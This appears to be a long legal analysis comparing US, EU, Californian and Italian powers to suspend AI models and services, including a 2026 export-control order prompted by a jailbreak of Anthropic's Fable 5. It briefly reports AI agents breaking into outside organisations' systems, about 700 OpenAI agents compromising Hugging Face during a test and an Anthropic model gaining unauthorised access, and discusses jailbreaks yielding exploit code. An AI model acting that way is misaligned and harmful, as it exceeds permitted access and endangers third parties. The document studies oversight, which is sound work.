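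The second is the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It allows the bureau to require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence in a listed country such as China, Russia or Iran. The regulation does not specify how likely such use or diversion must be, or how sure officials must be. A company may apply for a licence, but officials start with a presumption of refusal.

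Lutnick's letter stretched these powers. The regulation concerns listed countries, but the letter applied to every foreign national, including citizens of US allies. The department had also never before treated an AI model as a controlled item. A Biden administration rule from January 2025 had covered model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

The hardest claim to defend is that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

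Rozenshtein, a law professor, nevertheless considers the order at least plausible. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answers about attack software might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves and identified no such answers. The government might also argue that access gives away the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on millions of Fable 5's answers, a method called distillation. The essay compares this to giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program, which does not count as an export even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code.

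The department's argument is strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights directly and much weaker for ordinary users, who were nearly all of the people affected.

The government did not publish the order. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. Lutnick had mentioned the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, without explaining what use he feared or what evidence he had.

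Other departments had no formal say in the decision. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee in July that no such review took place before the letter and that none was required. He explained that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same process (S&P Global, 2026). Many more agencies took part in lifting the order than in imposing it. The Treasury, the NSA, the national cyber director and the White House science office joined the technical talks.

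### Little help from the courts

The Administrative Procedure Act is the general law on how US agencies make decisions. It requires many agencies to consult the public before making rules, and it lets people ask a court to overturn a decision that is arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts decisions under the export-control act from almost all of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its sections on judicial review.

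Anthropic therefore had fewer grounds to challenge the order than the ostrich farm, which could ask Canadian judges whether the order to kill its birds was reasonable. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that the department had no power to issue it. The second argument rarely succeeds. In Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo (2022), a federal appeals court required a Chinese yarn maker challenging export restrictions to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a clear statutory prohibition.

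The exemption does not cover civil fines, which the department can impose only after a formal hearing. Anthropic could perhaps have obtained a hearing by ignoring the letter, but it would have risked criminal prosecution. The Ohio Supreme Court thought it unfair to put Janice Cowan in a similar position over her dogs, and American dog owners now usually get a hearing without breaking the law first.

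Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), the company dropped the case after access returned, so the judge never decided whether using a model counts as an export.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly presented the government's case. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

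Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much less alarming incident, in which someone asked Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. By the company's account, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Anthropic's account of 30 June acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw. However, Anthropic tested eight other models and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. This is a strong reply to the fear that Chinese military intelligence would use Fable 5 for such work, because a Chinese model could do it too.

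Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's report that Anthropic had given her and concluded that Amazon's researchers had asked questions anyone defending a computer system would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter urging the government to lift the restrictions.

The government's best answer is that the jailbreak mattered because of what it might lead to. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same flaw in a weaker model, just as a loose kennel latch matters more when the dog can kill. Anthropic pointed out that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but it also expected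 that people would probably find some eventually.

Anthropic has the stronger argument about the technique Amazon found. Nobody has published evidence on how much further an attacker could have taken it. The official added that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. That requirement covers a type of model, defined by capability, although a particular jailbreak prompted the order.

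An earlier incident helps explain the concern about foreign intelligence. About two weeks before the order, the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had ended its access without needing a threat. The incident concerned Anthropic's choice of customers, which is a separate problem from a jailbreak of the public model.

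It is also unclear how carefully the government tested the jailbreak. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to CAISI as the office that does such work. If officials first heard about the jailbreak from Amazon on Thursday night, they had less than a day to test it before the letter went out. Anthropic says CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why they justified an emergency order.

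Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for the order's factual basis and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, who would decide whether to restore access, and on what criteria. Under dangerous-dog law, an owner could find most of the equivalent answers in a statute.

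### Speed, secrecy and politics

The government had reasons to act quickly and in private. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks claimed, delay would have given attackers more time to use it, and publishing the details would have shown more of them how. Officials had tried persuasion first, and one at the White House told Axios that "our hands were tied". A temporary suspension is also easier to defend on limited evidence than an order to kill an animal.

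These reasons do not justify keeping the details from Anthropic, which had to fix the flaw. The company said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Lutnick could also have published the legal basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it without telling attackers much.

Critics suspect the administration issued the order to pressure a company it disliked. In February 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in effect blacklisting it on national-security grounds, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. An administration official complained to Axios that "they screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might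 simply be a change in Anthropic's attitude.

A White House official insisted that the order had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. Some facts support this. The warning came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks, after technical changes. The government also asked OpenAI, which had signed its own contract with the Pentagon, to hold back a model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, accepts that another administration might have acted similarly, but argues that the secrecy and the history of conflict leave little reason to trust this one. Officials probably had both a real security concern and a grudge, and no independent body has examined how much each contributed.

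Two federal courts have disagreed about the supply-chain designation, which rests on different laws from the June order. Neither decision concerned the order itself. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

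### Executive Order 14409 and the delay to GPT-5.6

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which sets out a voluntary route for releasing powerful models. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide how strong a model's cyber abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

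The executive order says that its section on these models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. It also gives nobody the power to halt a model already in use. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without authority from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

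The June order made it much harder for companies to decline the government's requests. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned a general release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". The administration cleared the model for broad release on 8 July. Perez attributes the delay to voluntary agreements with the government, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor's models ordered offline. Kessler later made the threat fairly plain, telling the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order.

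Commentators with quite different politics have called the result de facto licensing. A writer for the Foundation for American Innovation argued this about the executive order when Trump signed it, and wrote on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that events had proved the argument right (*What Should Be Done*, 2026). The Center for American Progress took a similar view in August. It's a fair description of the effect, but an actual licensing law would normally include published criteria and a way to appeal.

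The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unreleased on 13 October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing them with other governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. A developer outside the talks therefore has no public document that explains when its model would be covered or what would satisfy the officials reviewing it.

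## Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a law, the EU AI Act, that expressly lets public authorities take AI off the market. The act treats models separately from the products that companies build with them. A general-purpose model, such as Claude Fable 5, can do many kinds of work. An AI system is a product people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. National authorities supervise most systems, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. No withdrawal or recall under the act had become public by early December 2026.

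### National orders against AI systems

Every EU country has market surveillance authorities, which remove unsafe products such as toys and kettles from shops. *Article 79*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, requires an authority to evaluate an AI system if it has "sufficient reason" to consider the system a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The act uses the definition of risk in EU product law, under which a product presents a risk if it could do more harm than is reasonable for its purpose and normal use. An authority can therefore evaluate a system before it has hurt anyone.

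To go further, the authority must usually find that the system breaks the act. It then requires the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. Suppose Spain's authority finds on Monday 10 January 2028 that a hiring program breaks the act's rules on training data, and orders the company to fix it. The deadline can be no later than 31 January. If the company does too little, the authority must restrict or ban the program in Spain, or have it withdrawn or recalled there, and notify the Commission and the other member states.

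If the notice reaches them on 2 February, they have three months, until 2 May, to object, or only 30 days if the system does something the act bans outright, such as social scoring. If nobody objects, the Spanish measure is treated as justified, and the other countries have to restrict the program too. One authority's findings can thus remove a product from 27 countries without anyone else examining the evidence. If there is an objection, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide whether the measure is justified, or 60 days for a banned practice. The Spanish ban stays in place in the meantime.

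Article 80 lets an authority challenge a provider that has wrongly classified its system as outside the high-risk category, which has the strictest rules. Article 83 covers paperwork faults, such as a missing safety mark or registration, and an authority can have the system withdrawn if the provider fails to correct them. Similarly, Oscar, the exempted pit bull type in England, came before the courts after his insurance lapsed.

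Article 82 is the exception to the rule that the authority must find a breach, and it applies when a high-risk system complies with the act but still presents a risk. After evaluating the system and consulting the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, the authority can require the company to remove the risk. The Commission then reviews the measure. Like livestock disease law, Article 82 can burden someone who has done nothing wrong. However, it requires officials to find a risk, whereas disease law allowed them to kill Geronimo the alpaca on suspicion of disease.

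### The Commission's powers over models

The act imposes its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although the provider can try to show otherwise. Like the English ban on certain dogs, the rule applies to a whole type and relies on a presumption about what belongs to it.

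*Article 90* lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office if the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. At least a simple majority of members must agree, according to *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* on the legislation site Springlex, and the panel must give its facts and reasons. An alert prompts the Commission to consider using its own powers but does not itself restrict the model. The Commission can also use those powers without an alert.

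The Commission can start by demanding documents under Article 91. It can do this without suspecting a violation, as long as it needs the information to check whether the provider complies with the act. If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the office can test the model under Article 92 after consulting a board of member states' representatives.

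Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the testers' access can include the source code, the weights and everything that the provider's own employees can reach. The European Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch the tests. With this access, officials would not have to choose, as outsiders did in June, between a provider's account of a jailbreak and another company's.

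*Article 93* contains the power to stop a model. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission can request that a provider:

- comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The requirement of serious and substantiated concern applies only to requests to reduce a risk. Read literally, the article lets the Commission have a model withdrawn on less evidence than it needs to request that a risk be reduced. EU judges would probably reject that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and the Commission would struggle to show that withdrawal was necessary if it had never tested the model. The article would still be clearer if it applied the same threshold, or a higher one, to withdrawal.

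Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores its request. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission cannot switch off the company's servers itself, so a provider willing to pay the fine could keep the model running while the dispute continued.

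The provider can also avoid an order by negotiating. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and end the case. Lutnick's conditions for lifting the controls on Fable 5 worked much the same way. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its promise or the model's risks change significantly.

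### Chatbots from the companies that make the models

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July, moved supervision of many popular products from national authorities to the AI Office. The office now supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. It can investigate on "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach. To enforce an order, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. It must publish decisions that find a breach or accept binding commitments, but Article 93 does not require publication of orders against models.

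The AI Office also gained a power from EU product law to have a product destroyed or made inoperable. This is the closest equivalent in the EU rules to an order to kill an animal. But the power covers AI systems, and the office probably could not use it to make a company delete the underlying model, which other products may also depend on.

### Emergency orders

The Commission's implementing regulation also lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. The Commission needs a "prima facie finding" that the provider has broken the act, meaning that the evidence appears to show a breach before the provider has fully answered it. This is probably a lower standard than more likely than not.

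The regulation sets no time limit on an emergency order. It also denies the provider access to the Commission's file until the Commission has sent the provider preliminary findings in a case about a fine. A provider could therefore lose access to the EU market before seeing the documents against it.

*Article 94*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives model providers the same procedural rights as companies facing orders under EU product law. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to reply before adopting it. In urgent cases they can act first, but must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. The US Supreme Court reached a similar compromise in the case of the racehorse trainer Barchi.

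A provider might also argue that the Commission had no authority to create this emergency power. The act authorises the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and fines but, unlike the EU's law on online platforms, has no article on interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only adds a procedure. Nobody has tested the point in court.

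### A model that can attack a water plant

Suppose a company releases a model called Alder in the EU on 11 January 2027. On 1 March, a university team shows the scientific panel a jailbreak that makes Alder write code for shutting down the pumps at a water plant. Nobody has used it in an attack.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the rules require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 March | The panel alerts the AI Office | A majority vote and reason to suspect a concrete risk |
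| 17 March | The Commission requests the company's safety tests by 31 March | A need for the information to check compliance |
| 6 April | The Commission asks for access to the weights by 20 April | Insufficient documents or a systemic risk to investigate, and consultation of the board |
| 28 May | Testers report that the jailbreak works | Serious and substantiated concern, if the Commission wants a better safeguard |
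| 1 June | The Commission tells the company why it may withdraw Alder | Normally at least ten working days to reply, until 15 June |
| 22 June | The Commission requests Alder's withdrawal from the EU | A withdrawal that is necessary and appropriate |
| 1 September | The company's time to challenge the request in court runs out | Two months from notification, plus ten days |

In this example, Alder stays on the market for 16 weeks after the team reports the jailbreak. The Commission could move faster or slower, because the rules set no deadline for finishing an investigation. The company could end the case sooner by offering a new classifier, as Anthropic did in Washington, if the Commission agreed that it worked.

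If someone had used Alder to stop a real water plant on 1 March, the Commission could have ordered Alder off the market within days. To issue this emergency order, the Commission would have needed evidence beyond the attack itself that the company had broken the act, for instance by failing to address a risk it knew about.

### Proof and the EU courts

The act's phrases for how much evidence is needed, from "reason to suspect" to "serious and substantiated concern", seem to rise in strength. The act sets no general standard of proof, such as the balance of probabilities, and no court has yet decided how much evidence each phrase requires.

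An older case about livestock suggests what evidence EU judges might expect. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. Pfizer, which made the drug, argued that the science was too uncertain. In 2002 the court now called the General Court upheld the ban, holding that authorities need not wait until a danger is fully proven but cannot act on a purely hypothetical one. By the same reasoning, the Commission could probably withdraw Alder before any attack if it had sound test results and not just a theory about what the model might do.

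A provider would challenge the withdrawal of its model by asking the General Court to annul it. Unlike an English dog owner's appeal, the case would not automatically pause the withdrawal. The provider would have to apply separately to the court's president for a suspension, and show that its case is plausible, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests is in its favour. The ostrich farm in Canada faced a very similar three-part test.

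The president can also grant a short suspension before hearing the Commission. A large AI company would have the most trouble proving irreparable harm, since EU judges do not usually treat lost money as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. A European start-up with a single model would have a better chance than Google. Pfizer failed to get the antibiotic ban suspended.

A provider may find it easier to show irreparable harm from an order to hand over secrets, because a court cannot make people forget them. In September 2023 the General Court's president suspended Amazon's duty to publish details of its advertising under the EU's law on online platforms. Six months later, the vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that decision, ruling that the public interest in the law outweighed Amazon's interest in delay. A secure transfer of weights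 to the AI Office would be even harder to stop, because the Commission would not publish them.

Even in the main case, the judges would check whether the Commission's evidence was accurate and could support its conclusion, rather than decide afresh whether to withdraw the model. They would leave the Commission considerable freedom on difficult technical questions. The act's *Recital 169*, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives the court unlimited jurisdiction over penalties, so it can set its own fine. A provider therefore gets a fuller review of a fine than of an order that removes its model from the market. Challenges to a national authority's order go to that country's courts, which apply their own rules on suspension.

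### Stops that companies operate themselves

Article 14, the act's best-known provision for stopping an AI system, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can halt them safely "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" (as quoted by Perez). The deployer chooses the overseer, and the article gives no power to a public authority. At a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications, the overseer might be an employee who stops the program after noticing that it is rejecting everyone from one district.

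Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend use of a high-risk system if the deployer has reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The deployer's report could give the authority sufficient reason to open its own evaluation, but the deployer must suspend use whether or not any official agrees.

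Many model providers have also promised to withdraw any of their models that become too dangerous. They made this promise by signing the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Under the chapter, a company must define in advance which risks it considers acceptable. If a model's risks exceed that limit, or soon will, the company must act, which can mean withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

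A provider knows far more about its model than the Commission, so it may notice a danger first. But it also sets the limit, judges whether the model has crossed it, and loses revenue if it decides that the model has. Signing the code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the act, as the European Parliament and Council noted in the Digital Omnibus, so the Commission can still investigate a company that claims to have followed the code.

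### What applies now

The Digital Omnibus postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but left the Commission's powers over models on schedule.

| Rules | When they apply |
| --- | --- |
| Commission enforcement against general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2026, or from August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| National procedure for AI systems that present a risk | Since 2 August 2026 |
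| Stop function, deployer's duty to suspend and other duties for high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts |

PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the later date for older models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are too new for that date to apply, so the Commission can already use its powers over them.

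National authorities have an enforcement procedure but, for now, few rules to enforce. They can act against banned practices and against transparency breaches that present a risk. Since 2 December 2026, the banned practices have included offering apps designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Such an app is a more likely first target than a hiring program. Article 82 probably does not apply to any system yet, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system.

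Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for telling the Commission which office would be their point of contact. Only eight had named one by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

The Commission has so far publicly used only its power to request information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke into other organisations' computers. In July, about 700 agents in an internal OpenAI test with reduced safeguards compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Perez). An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

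The AI Office asked the companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

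The Commission may struggle to gather the evidence for such an order. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that many of the act's duties depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market, and OpenAI's agents were in an internal test. Withdrawing a product would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents got out of a test that involved no customers.

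## Two earlier suspensions: Cruise's driverless taxis and ChatGPT in Italy

In 2023, three years before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act against models, two regulators took AI services out of use under other laws. In March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT. In October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a taxi company controlled by General Motors. Neither regulator went to court or held a hearing first. ChatGPT returned to Italy within a month, but Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service.

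### The collision and the video

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her another 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to The Drive's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxi Operations Over Risk to Public Safety*. She survived with serious injuries.

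Pulling over was meant to be a safety measure, but it did more harm than staying in place would have. When Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars, it explained that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and therefore moved the taxi out of traffic.

Officials from the California DMV and the highway patrol met Cruise the next day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension*, the video they saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

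Vice's *California DMV Suspends Cruise's Self-Driving Car License After Pedestrian Injury* reported that a Cruise spokesperson, Hannah Lindow, disputed that the company had failed to provide the full video at the first meeting. Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and notified another state regulator when it released the firm's report (Cruise, 2024). The investigators found that staff had tried to play the full video to several regulators but that poor internet connections had probably interfered. They also found that staff who knew about the dragging had not pointed it out. The first finding makes a deliberate edit less likely, but the second supports the DMV's complaint that nobody told it the most important fact about the crash.

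### Suspension through a permit

Cruise needed one DMV permit to test cars without a safety driver and another to deploy them for public use. On 24 October the DMV suspended both, with immediate effect. It did not need a judge's approval, because a company may not run driverless cars on California's roads without a permit.

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four provisions, none of which specifies a standard of proof. Two let the DMV suspend a deployment permit if the vehicles' performance shows that they are not safe for the public, or if the manufacturer has "misrepresented any information" about the safety of its technology. The other two cover testing: the DMV can act if anything a manufacturer does or fails to do makes its testing an unreasonable risk to the public, and it must suspend the testing permit immediately if the safety of people on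 the road requires it.

They are all conduct rules, and the DMV let Cruise's rival Waymo go on running driverless taxis in the same city. But the DMV stopped Cruise's whole fleet because of what one car had done. That makes sense because the cars shared their software, so another would probably have reacted the same way. A court can infer much less about a keeper's other dogs from one dog's bite.

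The DMV had already tried a narrower measure in August, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of the company's taxis collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed.

The October suspension took effect immediately, but it came 22 days after the crash and 11 days after the DMV received the full video. Cruise's taxis stayed on the road during those 22 days. A permit lets a regulator stop a service quickly once it decides to, but the regulator still has to find out what happened, and in this case the best evidence came from the company's own cameras.

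### Withheld evidence as a reason to suspend

A regulator in that position has good reason to treat misleading information as a ground for suspension in itself. If a company leaves the worst part out of one crash report, officials cannot know what is missing from its other reports, so a clean safety record is no longer reassuring. Without such a rule, a company could also benefit from hiding evidence, because the regulator would have less proof that its cars were dangerous.

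The rule is open to abuse, though, because as the DMV quoted it, it does not mention intent. An official could suspend a company over an honest mistake or a bad internet connection, so the company needs a prompt hearing after the suspension, like the one the US Supreme Court required for the racehorse trainer Barchi. Cruise had five days to challenge its suspension, according to the Times of San Diego.

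Dangerous-dog law has no obvious equivalent to California's rule, probably because a bite usually leaves a victim who can describe it. An English court could presumably count a keeper's lies to the police against them when deciding whether they are fit to have charge of a dog. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a model provider for supplying misleading information, but Article 93 does not list this as a reason to withdraw the model. California's rule would add that reason, and AI regulators arguably need it more than the DMV does, since a provider holds nearly all the records of what its model has done.

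### Getting the permits back

The DMV set no end date for the suspension. It told Cruise what to do before applying for reinstatement but did not announce the steps, and it would not approve an application until Cruise had met the requirements "to the department's satisfaction". Cruise now had to persuade the DMV that its cars were safe. In England, the keeper of a dog that has injured someone faces a similar burden, but a court decides whether the evidence is good enough.

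Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver, so it could work on the problem and gather evidence that the fix worked while a person was ready to brake. This was a better interim restriction than the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which at first barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the models the company had to repair.

Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless service in the rest of the country. Other agencies then penalised the company for what it had left out of its accounts of the crash:

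- The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, imposed a penalty of $112,500 in June 2024. Cruise had offered $75,000.
- The federal road-safety regulator imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports.
- In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

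The admission concerned a report to the federal regulator, so it did not settle what the DMV had seen at the meeting.

In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business, into which it had put more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. The suspension, though legally temporary, probably hastened that decision by keeping Cruise off the road while Waymo grew. It certainly mattered more to the company than the roughly $2.1 million in penalties.

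### California's rules in 2026

California still uses permits, but rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 give it more ways to intervene before suspending one. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the rules as the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless cars in 2018. They also allow heavy driverless trucks on the state's roads.

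Since 1 July, police officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy Duty Deployment* (2026). These notices should give the DMV some evidence that does not come from the company. The DMV can also send manufacturers "Preliminary Information Notices". AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, adds a very narrow kind of stop. Emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

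The United States requires no such permit to release a language model, so officials have no permit to suspend. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick achieved a result similar to a suspension by telling Anthropic that it now needed a licence, which it did not have. The DMV, by contrast, applied rules that Cruise could read before it put a car on the road.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

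On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. The Garante opened an inquiry after press reports about the leak. On 30 March its president, Pasquale Stanzione, issued an urgent order against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Stanzione, the authority's president, issued the order alone. The four-member panel normally makes such decisions, but the authority's rules let the president act when a matter cannot wait for a meeting. The panel must then ratify the order at its next meeting, within 30 days, or the order lapses. The panel ratified Stanzione's order on 8 April.

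The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, according to an English translation (Garante, 2023). OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done and respond to the allegations, and 60 days to challenge the order in court. Disobeying the order was a crime that carried up to two years in prison.

A critic on the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, objected that the order did not explain why the matter was too urgent for the panel. The complaint was fair. The order mentioned that children under 13 might see unsuitable answers, but this had been true since ChatGPT's release four months earlier. Ratification put the decision before more people, but all of them belonged to the same authority.

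In its order, the Garante alleged four breaches of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but did not include the leak that had prompted the inquiry. Liguori and Foco (2023) match the alleged breaches to GDPR articles in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*. The Garante had to show only that OpenAI appeared to be breaking the law, not that ChatGPT had injured anyone.

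Italy's order stopped OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, but did not require it to shut ChatGPT down. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy. A provider can estimate a user's location from their internet connection much more easily than it can check their nationality, so Italy's order, unlike the American one in 2026, did not cut off the rest of the world. But the block dealt with only part of the problem, because the order also protected people in Italy who had never used ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had used to train it, and the trained model kept running everywhere else.

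### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

OpenAI's managers met the panel by video on 5 April, and the company asked the Garante to lift the order. On 11 April the Garante published nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Garante would suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI said on 28 April that it had met them, and The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023) reported that ChatGPT was available in Italy again that day.

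| Alleged breach | Main conditions | What OpenAI reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People did not know how OpenAI used their data | Publish an explanation and link to it at sign-up | It had done both |
| OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data | Rely on consent or "legitimate interest", not a contract, and let people object | It relied on legitimate interest and offered objection forms |
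| ChatGPT gave false information about people | Let people have errors corrected or, if that was impossible, have their data deleted | It was still researching correction but would accept requests |
| Nothing checked users' ages | Ask users their age | It asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm their age |

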